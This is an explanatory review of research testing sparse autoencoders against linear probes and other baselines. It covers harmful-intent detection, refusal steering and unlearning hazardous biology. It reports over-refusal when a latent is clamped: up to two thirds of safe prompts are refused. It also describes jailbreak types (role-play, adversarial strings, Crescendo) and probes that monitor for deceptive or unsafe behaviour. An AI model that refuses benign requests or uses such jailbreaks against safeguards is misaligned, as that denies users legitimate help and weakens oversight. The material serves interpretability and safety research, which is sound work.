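| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Quiver |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped, with a clean test set | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Altered test prompts for eight datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

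In standard conditions, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks and replaced the baseline on those tasks. Average test performance across all 113 fell slightly. Results on the other tasks didn't change, so the SAE probes must have done slightly worse overall than the baselines on those 14.

SAE probes didn't help when data was scarce either, with a negligible average gain at every training size. The test often selected SAE probes when there were very few examples, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Under class imbalance, the test selected SAE probes more often at the extremes, again with no average gain. In some settings it selected them on as many as 40 datasets, so rare selection doesn't explain the lack of a gain.

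With label noise, logistic regression on raw activations did at least as well as the SAE probe on average, but the SAE probe still had the higher test score on many datasets. In this condition, the study's LessWrong post used an autoencoder with 1 million latents and kept the top 100, while the paper used one with 16,000 and kept 128. This change may explain some of the drop from the post's 60%.

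To test distribution shift, the researchers used harder versions of two existing tests of grammar and logic, translated the prompts of three datasets, and changed the names in three others or replaced them with those of cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one of the translated tasks, the latent that activated on "living room" in English didn't activate on the French phrase.

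This conflicts with the best evidence for latents in the study by Bricken and colleagues, where the latent classifier did better on translated and encoded prompts. Subhash and Josh point out that the earlier result came from one dataset and had no margins of error. They attribute their own failures on translated text to autoencoders trained mostly on English. Eight datasets are too few to show that latents generalise badly as a rule, but these results do not support the hope that they would generalise better.

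The results for Llama 3.1 8B followed the same overall pattern, both in standard conditions and with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. On a few datasets, SAE probes had a larger advantage than on any dataset with Gemma, but the average difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't repeat the distribution-shift experiments on Llama.

### The baseline illusion

Kantamneni and colleagues then asked why Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for latents. One possible reason was the choice of dataset. SAE probes did perform better on a few datasets, and the bioweapons prompts, which weren't public, might have been another. The other possible reason was max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. Bricken and colleagues had applied it to raw activations as well as to latents.

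Taking each coordinate's maximum across tokens is a sensible way to pool latents but a poor way to pool raw activations. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. A single residual stream coordinate usually has no such meaning, because concepts lie along directions that combine many coordinates. In an invented example, a concept lies along w = (1, −1) and two tokens have activations (3, −2) and (−1, 4). The first token scores 3 + 2 = 5, a strong signal. The coordinate-wise maximum, (3, 4), mixes coordinates from different tokens and scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the signal is lost.

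To give the baseline a better way to use the whole prompt, the researchers trained a probe with attention pooling. It learns two vectors, q and v. For a prompt with activations h₁, h₂, … , hₙ,

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ))

score = a₁(v·h₁) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ)

The vector v scores each token as an ordinary linear probe would. The vector q determines each token's weight, and the first formula, softmax, ensures the weights are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is mean pooling.

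In the earlier example, a linear probe scored five tokens −3, −2, 4, −2 and −2. If q·h is 3 for the third token and 0 for the others, then, since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the third token gets a weight of 20.1/24.1, or about 0.83, and each of the others gets about 0.04. The prompt's score is then about 2.96, which gives a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.27 for mean pooling. The attention probe can learn from the training data which tokens to emphasise, whereas mean and max pooling apply a fixed rule.

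The researchers compared the methods on a random sample of the datasets, using 128 latents for each SAE probe:

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last comparison, the quiver test chose between the last-token and pooled versions of both the latent probes and the baseline. Latents had appeared to help on a fifth of the tasks in the second comparison, but more than half of that advantage disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole prompt.

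The counts behind these percentages are small. The paper gives the sample size as 60, but its results table lists 46 datasets, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. On hate speech, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.788 for the best of six SAE probes and 0.722 for the last-token baseline. On messages that expressed happiness, the best SAE probe scored 0.853, slightly above the attention probe at 0.851, and the last-token baseline scored 0.787.

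EleutherAI, an open research group, says in its blog post *attention probes* that this is the earliest attention probe it knows of. The group tested several variants on other datasets. A probe with a single q and v, the kind used here, gave mixed results against mean pooling, while one with eight such pairs mostly did better. The baseline that reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7% may therefore not have been the strongest available.

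### A study that favoured latents

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion on tasks closer to detecting harmful intent. They tested detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and multilingual toxic text, using three Gemma 2 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters.

Their method kept every latent instead of selecting a few. They summed each latent's activation over all the tokens, replaced the sum with 1 if it was greater than 1 and with 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. For example, a latent with an activation of 0.4 on each of three tokens has a sum of 1.2, which becomes 1. If it is active on only one of those tokens, the sum is 0.4, which becomes 0.

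They measured success by macro F1. For one class, F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages a score for each class that combines precision, the share of prompts assigned to the class that belong there, and recall, the share of prompts in the class that the classifier finds. The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 and often beat both baselines, a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on weighted word counts. When the researchers varied the amount of training data for the toxicity task, the SAE classifiers scored 0.85 to 0.90 and the last-token probes 0.80 to 0.85. Classifiers that used a few latents, chosen by difference in means, a method Kantamneni and colleagues also used, scored 0.75 to 0.80.

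The neural baseline used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used all of them. The same imbalance raised the SAE win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% in the other study. EleutherAI later collected activations from two small Gemma models on the datasets named in Gallifant and colleagues' code, including the jailbreak set, and found that mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes. The last-token baseline was therefore probably weak on these tasks. EleutherAI didn't train any SAE probes, so its results don't show how much of the SAE classifier's advantage would remain against a pooled baseline.

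The advantage was also less consistent than the best scores suggest. Across the toxicity experiments, which included training in one language and testing in another, classifiers using the full set of latents reached the highest scores but varied widely. Classifiers using a few selected latents scored higher on average. When classifiers trained on English were tested on other languages, their F1 scores fell by 15 to 20%.

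Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to ones and zeros in their pooling experiment, and it made the SAE probes worse. They took each latent's maximum instead of its sum and used 128 latents instead of all of them, so this wasn't an exact replication. In a later version of their paper, Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the task or how the latents were selected may explain the disagreement, and leave the question to future work. Comparing their classifier with mean- and attention-pooled probes on the same prompts would be a more direct test.

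### Objections to the design

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that the study used the same layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few latents at layer 12 but only indirectly at layer 20. At the wrong layer, a linear probe can still combine thousands of weakly related numbers, while an SAE probe can use only 16 or 128 latents. The commenter proposed adding every method at several layers to the quiver. Someone agreed in a reply that the fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The study has no experiment that resolves this.

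The commenter also doubted that even an ideal autoencoder would do well on this test. If a model has no feature for "the second sentence follows from the first", an autoencoder can't recover one, but a baseline can still combine weaker clues to predict the answer. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on small models trained to play board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

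They regard probing as a better measure of an autoencoder than reconstruction error, but still a proxy. They present their study as one data point rather than a rejection of SAEs. Subhash and Josh nevertheless think that more successful applications are needed to justify further work on SAEs in their current form.

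## March 2025: the harmful-intent test at Google DeepMind

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had good reason to want sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to succeed. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) published Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of SAEs for two of its Gemma 2 models. The team judged its work that year mainly by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, a choice it later regretted. In December 2025, its researchers wrote that they couldn't say how small the error needed to be, or what a given error showed about what SAEs can do. In the harmful-intent experiment, which they reported in March 2025, they tested SAEs on a practical task instead.

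### Why the team chose this task

Smith and colleagues describe two hopes for SAEs. The more ambitious one is that latents match a canonical set of concepts inside the model. The team thought current SAEs were far from this and doubted that such a set exists. A latent's weak activations often don't fit its description. Another problem is absorption, where a latent for animals might stay inactive on the word "dog" because a separate latent for dogs already covers it.

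The modest hope is that even an imperfect understanding of a model is enough for important tasks, such as detecting whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. The team needed a way to tell whether SAEs were making progress towards such tasks. It reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with these tasks later, they should already make possible something that other methods can't easily do.

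The researchers therefore looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and gave SAEs a plausible advantage. The team would have been encouraged even if SAE probes had only come close to the baseline's score, as long as they worked in a clearly different way. A failure would also be of some use, because researchers could run the same test on later SAEs.

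The team expected the linear probe to do better than SAE probes on prompts like those in the training set, because its direction is learned from labels and SAEs are trained without them. Under distribution shift, they expected SAE probes to do better, especially those using one or a few latents. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that each concept had its own latent or small cluster of latents.

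A sparse probe might then be safer, because a linear probe can pick up many accidental cues at once, such as punctuation and sentence length. In an invented example, 200 cues each add 0.01 to a borderline prompt's score. Together they add 2, which raises the estimated probability of harmful intent from 0.50 to 0.88. A probe restricted to five latents can't give each of those 200 cues its own weight.

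### The training prompts and the shifted test

Smith and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model in the 113-dataset study. They read its activations at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The shifted test used other sources and new disguises.

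| | Training and validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), a set of prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks around harmful requests | Four | Two others |
| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | Count the words; ignore one numbered instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; suggest synonyms |
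| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Most of the six jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, but one in the training set adds a string of characters from earlier research on automated attacks. The team tried to vary the types of jailbreak in both the training and test sets. Where it had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder. It also avoided very long jailbreaks because they slowed down the collection of activations.

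To classify the prompts in the shifted test correctly, a probe had to avoid flagging harmful text inside two tasks and flag harmful requests inside two jailbreaks, with none of these tasks or jailbreaks in its training data.

The shift between the training and test data was smaller in one respect than the table suggests. Role-play appears in both sets, so at least some of the test jailbreaks were new prompts that used a familiar technique. The results can't show how well a probe would detect harmful intent disguised in a way unlike anything in its training data.

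### Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat

After some disappointing probe results, the researchers suspected that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in conversation. The team had trained these SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chat data.

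Both remedies improved the SAE probes by about the same amount, but the probes still performed worse than the linear probe. The team used fine-tuned SAEs for its remaining experiments because they were quicker to produce. It also tried several variations, including resetting some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were already in use and couldn't adapt, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. The researchers found no significant differences among the variations, but they acknowledge that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal any.

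They also collected automated ratings of the latents' descriptions and weighted each rating by how often the latent was active, because a plain average can hide poor ratings for the most active latents. Suppose nine latents each score 0.9 and are each active on 1% of tokens, while a tenth scores 0.1 and is active on 41%. The plain average is 0.82. The weighted average is (9 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41) / 50, or about 0.24, which better reflects the ratings of the latents active in a typical text.

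These ratings didn't track the probe results. Fine-tuning with reset latents could lower the ratings below those of the original chat SAEs while still improving the probes, so a team that relied on the ratings alone could have rejected a useful change. The researchers suggest that short fine-tuning leaves the new latents poorly trained in general but still helps with a chat task.

Google DeepMind kept the fine-tuning method for *Gemma Scope 2*, a later collection for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made every chat SAE in it by fine-tuning an existing SAE on replies that the models had written.

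### Results

| Probe | Prompts like the training set | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on raw activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC about 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse; could not fit the training set | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| Several latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear, on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 to 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below; 0.039 after fine-tuning |

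The prediction was wrong. The linear probe lost almost no accuracy when the sources and disguises changed, while the sparse probes did well in distribution but generalised less well. Smith and colleagues were surprised by the gap and by how well the linear probe did in absolute terms. They expect developers to find many practical uses for linear probes as monitors of unsafe behaviour that need little computation.

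According to the post's summary, a sparse probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set. In the detailed results, which cover probes with 2 to 50 latents, five are enough to close most of the gap to the linear probe, although a small gap generally remains. Sparse probes of both sizes were less robust than the linear probe under distribution shift.

The team estimated that fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. It especially helped probes on single latents, which suggests that the fine-tuned SAEs had latents that matched harmful intent more closely.

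For the last row of the table, the team rebuilt each activation vector from all the latents, rather than a selected few, and trained an ordinary linear probe on the rebuilt vectors. This measures how much useful information the SAE loses when the probe isn't restricted to a few latents. Nobody would use it as a detector, because the raw activations are already available.

With the original SAE, the loss was 0.00087 on the training prompts and 0.0018 on the in-distribution test prompts, but 0.048 under distribution shift. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the probe on reconstructions scored about 0.95 under shift. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 puts about 50 in 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 1,000 at an AUROC of 0.999. An SAE that seems almost lossless on familiar prompts can therefore still make a probe much less reliable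 on unfamiliar ones.

Fine-tuning reduced this loss under distribution shift by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. In distribution, the loss rose slightly, from 0.0013 to 0.0024. Chat data seems to have done more to concentrate the relevant information in a few latents than to recover what the SAE discarded. The team reports the sparse-probe results mainly as plots, so the reconstruction experiment gives the clearest number for how far SAEs fell short.

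### A test that SAEs could fail but not win

The linear probe left almost no room for improvement. On the shifted test, a perfect SAE probe would have beaten its AUROC by at most about 0.001.

Even that small gain would have depended on very few prompts. If the 3,850 shifted examples were split into 1,925 harmful and 1,925 harmless prompts, a single harmless prompt that scored above every harmful one would misrank 1,925 of the 1,925 × 1,925 pairs, lowering the AUROC by 1/1,925, or about 0.0005. Two such prompts would account for the entire 0.001. If their labels were debatable, it would be unclear whether a method that ranked them differently was better or worse.

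This test could therefore show that SAE probes were worse than linear probes or about as good, but not that they were better. The team's standard of success partly allowed for this, since the team would have accepted a close score from a different kind of probe. But testing the prediction that SAE probes would generalise *better* required a task on which the baseline made more mistakes. Many of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used met this requirement, and SAE probes gained nothing on average there either.

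The negative result holds despite the ceiling effect. Sparse probes that were nearly perfect in distribution did worse on the shifted prompts, so the shift was hard enough to separate them from the linear probe. They also scored far enough below the linear probe that the task can still measure progress from one SAE to the next.

It's less clear what the linear probe's own score means. A probe could reach 0.999 because it detects harmful intent, or because the harmful prompts in the training and test sources share wording that the harmless ones lack. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods based on short word sequences detected malicious inputs about as well as probes did, and that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. The hard negatives in the Google DeepMind test offer some protection against this problem. A classifier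 trained and tested on the same sets using only the words of the prompts would have shown how much, but Smith and colleagues report no such baseline.

The team's use of SAEs to clean the data also complicates the comparison. The researchers inspected the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, found accidental differences in formatting, and removed them before training the probes. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned some of the accidental patterns and done worse under shift. The researchers say that the cleaning "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs".

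How far it does so is uncertain, because the sparse probes benefited too. One of the best single latents in the uncleaned data responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless set, and an automatic selection rule could easily have chosen it. The researchers also think they could have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools. Training both kinds of probe on the uncleaned prompts would show which kind the cleaning helped more, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

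### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

The team announced in the same post that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. It planned instead to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and differences between models.

Smith and colleagues call the probing results from their harmful-intent test disheartening, but not enough by themselves to justify the change. Other groups had also found negative results in probing, unlearning and steering, and most of the successes with clear baselines involved niche or contrived tasks. One such task involved a simple concept, whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use to search text).

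The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to draw conclusions from a few tasks, since SAEs may succeed because a task was convenient or fail because it was unsuitable. Even several successes might not justify training SAEs. The researchers give more weight to the overall pattern, reasoning that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so difficult to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines.

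The DeepMind team still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets, and said they might return to the subject if its main problems became easier to solve. They advised people who still work on SAEs to spend less effort on reconstruction and sparsity scores and more on the faults that make SAEs perform poorly on practical tasks. They also suggested looking for methods that need less compute. If SAEs don't recover a model's true concepts, there is less reason to spend extra compute on the most accurate ones.

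Google DeepMind's team still held this view in December 2025, when they wrote that the prediction about generalisation "by and large seems to have been false". They noted an exception in one study, where SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not on English-only data. They thought they would have struggled to reach a confident decision about SAEs without practical tasks. The experience also contributed to a broader change of direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented this change as a move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards work that researchers can check on current models.

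Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In it, the company repeated that fundamental research on such tools was no longer a priority and said it hoped other researchers would find them useful.

### Disagreement about how much the result should count

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said its members disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment. He said this in an exchange on X that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments under the post. Nanda argued that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should be useful on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with an SAE probe slightly worse than the linear probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right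 concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the post, wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work on model internals and evaluations.

Tom McGrath, another participant in the exchange, defended the research because he thinks unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new about a model, whereas a probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already labelled. Nanda agreed that finding unexpected concepts remained promising. He said the experiment had tested two stronger hopes, that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and that they would break activations down completely.

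Marks argued that sparse probes test neither hope. Even if an SAE broke every activation down completely into understandable concepts, he said, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, writing that in hindsight they are much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe under distribution shift.

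His objection is persuasive for the sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to the reconstruction experiment. If an SAE captured everything in the activations, the reconstructed vectors would equal the originals and a linear probe would do equally well on both. The drop of 0.048 is therefore direct evidence that these SAEs missed something that matters for this task.

Marks also thought the team was wrong to blame SAEs. He considers a linear probe an ordinary machine-learning baseline when it is used only as a classifier and nobody studies its direction. If such a baseline wins, he thinks people should lower their estimate of how much the task needs interpretability, rather than their estimate of SAEs in particular. Nanda's practical argument holds despite this criticism, since a developer choosing a detector would still have picked the linear probe.

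Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair from the start. An SAE loses some information when it encodes an activation, and what remains depends nearly linearly on the original vector. The commenter inferred that an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can, and is therefore weaker at finding a concept that humans have already defined and labelled.

The point about information is correct, but the inference is too strong. Latents have thresholds, so SAE probes can represent some patterns that linear probes can't. Suppose an activation is a single number h. One latent equals h when h is above 1 and is otherwise zero, and another equals −h when h is below −1 and is otherwise zero. A probe that adds the two latents and subtracts 1 gives 2 at h = 3, 2 at h = −3 and −1 at h = 0, so it flags both extremes but not the middle. A linear probe can't do this because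 its score at 0 is always the average of its scores at 3 and −3, so if it flags both extremes it must also flag the middle. However, the shifted test gave no sign that this difference helped SAE probes.

The same commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An SAE could then capture the model's concept accurately and still lose to a linear probe, because the labels follow the human concept. The model's concept would be more interesting to someone trying to understand the model. The commenter proposed using the activations partway through a prompt to predict whether the model will go on to refuse, a test that doesn't depend on human labels for harm. If an SAE lost to a linear probe on that task, it would be failing to describe the model's behaviour, and a mismatch with human definitions of harm couldn't explain the loss.

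## The same comparison in steering, unlearning and deception detection

Detectors only read a model's activations, but researchers also hope to change them, for example to make a model refuse more requests or to remove dangerous knowledge. SAEs looked well suited to this because each latent has a direction that researchers can add or subtract. SAEs again did worse than simpler methods on most of these tasks, but there were exceptions, and some baselines were much stronger than others.

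### Steering and concept detection on AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that the text takes on a chosen property. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) and several other methods. They also tested most of these methods as detectors.

The researchers used chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a latent that supposedly matched it. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples were hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

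One of the simplest methods was difference-in-means, which Zhao and colleagues had used to find their harmfulness direction:

w = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

The method detects the concept by scoring each token by h·w, and steers towards it by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. If the positive average is (3, 1) and the negative average is (1, 1), their difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives w = (1, 0). A token with activation (2.5, 0) then scores 2.5, and steering with α = 4 moves (1, 1) to (5, 1).

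A language model judged the steered responses. It gave each one 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, so is the overall score, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in nonsensical text.

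| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
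| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from using automated descriptions to pick the latent. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels instead, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, 0.025 below difference-in-means. They acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor SAE results.

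The word-count classifier did almost as well as the better SAE method, which raises doubts about the detection task. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model under test wrote the ordinary negative ones. A trained classifier could therefore have scored higher partly by recognising which model wrote the text. The hard negatives limit this shortcut because GPT-4o mini wrote those too.

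In steering, the latent chosen with labelled examples did slightly worse than the one chosen by description. The linear probe did worse than both, even though it was an excellent detector. A direction that correlates with a concept may have little effect on what the model writes.

Prompting is a very strong baseline for steering, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Difference-in-means is more comparable to SAEs because it also adds a single direction to the activations. It beat SAEs on roughly 60% of concepts, a much smaller lead than prompting had.

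### Replies to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the latents had poor labels. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

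When they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, the average scores for several forums were about as high as the LoRA score reported for AxBench, but prompting was still better. They also steered with 100 random latents under their original descriptions and got low scores, largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement didn't come from more lenient scoring.

However, the two sets of scores are for different concepts. AxBench specifies a concept and tests how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that some latent already represented well, and many of their tags, such as "baseball", are simpler than the AxBench descriptions. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, which suggests they were easier. The LoRA figure comes from the original concepts, so nobody knows how well LoRA would do on the new ones.

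Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, and say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. The reply does show that some latents steer much better than their published descriptions suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

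A newer comparison again favours raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two scores come from different layers, 20 and 25, so the survey doesn't attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

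### Steering a model to refuse

The obvious safety use of steering is to make a model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents were active as it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped candidate latents, holding each at a high value on every token, and measured refusals on 250 test prompts. Latent 22373 raised refusals most consistently.

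The baseline was a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them adversarial. Crescendo is a jailbreak spread over several turns, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Method | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Crescendo success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
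| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% |

Steering greatly increased refusals of single unsafe prompts, to a rate far above that with the system prompt. But at the higher steering setting, the model also refused two thirds of the safe prompts, and its MMLU score fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. Against Crescendo, the system prompt worked slightly better than either steering setting and lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point.

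The researchers found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions, so extra refusals don't explain the lower exam scores. The model had become much more likely to choose option C. Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, could reduce accuracy even further. In one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from forcing a latent to be active all the time, whatever it represents. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B produced the same kind of trade-off, with MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

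O'Brien and colleagues compared SAE steering only with the system prompt and a method that increases the model's attention to it. They left out an important baseline, difference-in-means, which computes a direction from contrasting prompts and which other researchers had already used to steer refusal. We therefore can't tell from their results whether an SAE finds a better refusal direction. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. This would leave most safe prompts unaffected, but the system would then depend on a good detector of harmful intent.

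### Removing knowledge of hazardous biology

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model without harming the rest. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, October 2024) tested SAEs on two small versions of Gemma, using WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the older model.

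To select latents, they discarded those that were active too often on Wikipedia text, then took the remaining ones that were most often active on text about hazardous biology. They set a selected latent to a fixed negative value only when it became active, so the intervention was narrower than the constant clamping in the refusal experiment.

Setting the latent to zero had no effect. In one case study, a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the correct answer, A, with over 99% probability. Setting the latent to about −20 made it give a wrong answer, C, with the same confidence, and this change held for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. A model that had lost the knowledge might be expected to guess instead of answering confidently.

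The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an existing fine-tuning method. RMU changes weights in three layers to disrupt activations on hazardous text while preserving them on Wikipedia text. The SAE method reduced WMDP-bio accuracy by a similar amount but did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. However, it did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

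RMU was a demanding baseline because its developers designed it for unlearning, but it also failed to make models answer as if they simply lacked the knowledge. After RMU, the older Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs, or the way researchers intervene on them, would have to improve a great deal to compete with RMU. Their SAE method also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it could only protect a model that users access through a company's servers.

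A control experiment casts some doubt on whether the latents located the knowledge. The researchers kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the activations in random directions. Unlearning became much worse on the newer Gemma model but worked just as well on the older one. This suggests that the older model's latents served mainly as detectors of biology text, and that almost any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

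Later work on the approach includes *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026).

### What SAEBench made of the unlearning test

*SAEBench*, whose team included all three researchers from the unlearning study, made the experiment one of its eight measures. For each SAE, it tries 16 combinations of settings, varying the number of latents, the cut-off for activity on Wikipedia text and the size of the negative value. The result is the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the combinations that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions the model could already answer. If three combinations reduced WMDP-bio accuracy to 80%, 55% and 30%, but the third also reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions to 95%, the result would be 55%.

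This makes it easy to compare SAEs with each other, but the comparison no longer includes RMU. The baseline in the charts is principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels, so an SAE could score best on this measure and still be worse than fine-tuning. The paper states that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks. Its unlearning measure is also limited, because Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, and SAEs from the deepest layers tested scored close to zero.

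Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that learns broad and narrow concepts together, outperformed other SAEs on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. The RAVEL measure better shows how far SAEs are from a supervised method. It tests, for example, whether an intervention can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving its language as French. *SAEBench* reports a score of 0.87 for a method trained directly on the task. In 2026 Chanin measured 0.706 for a standard Gemma Scope SAE, though differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

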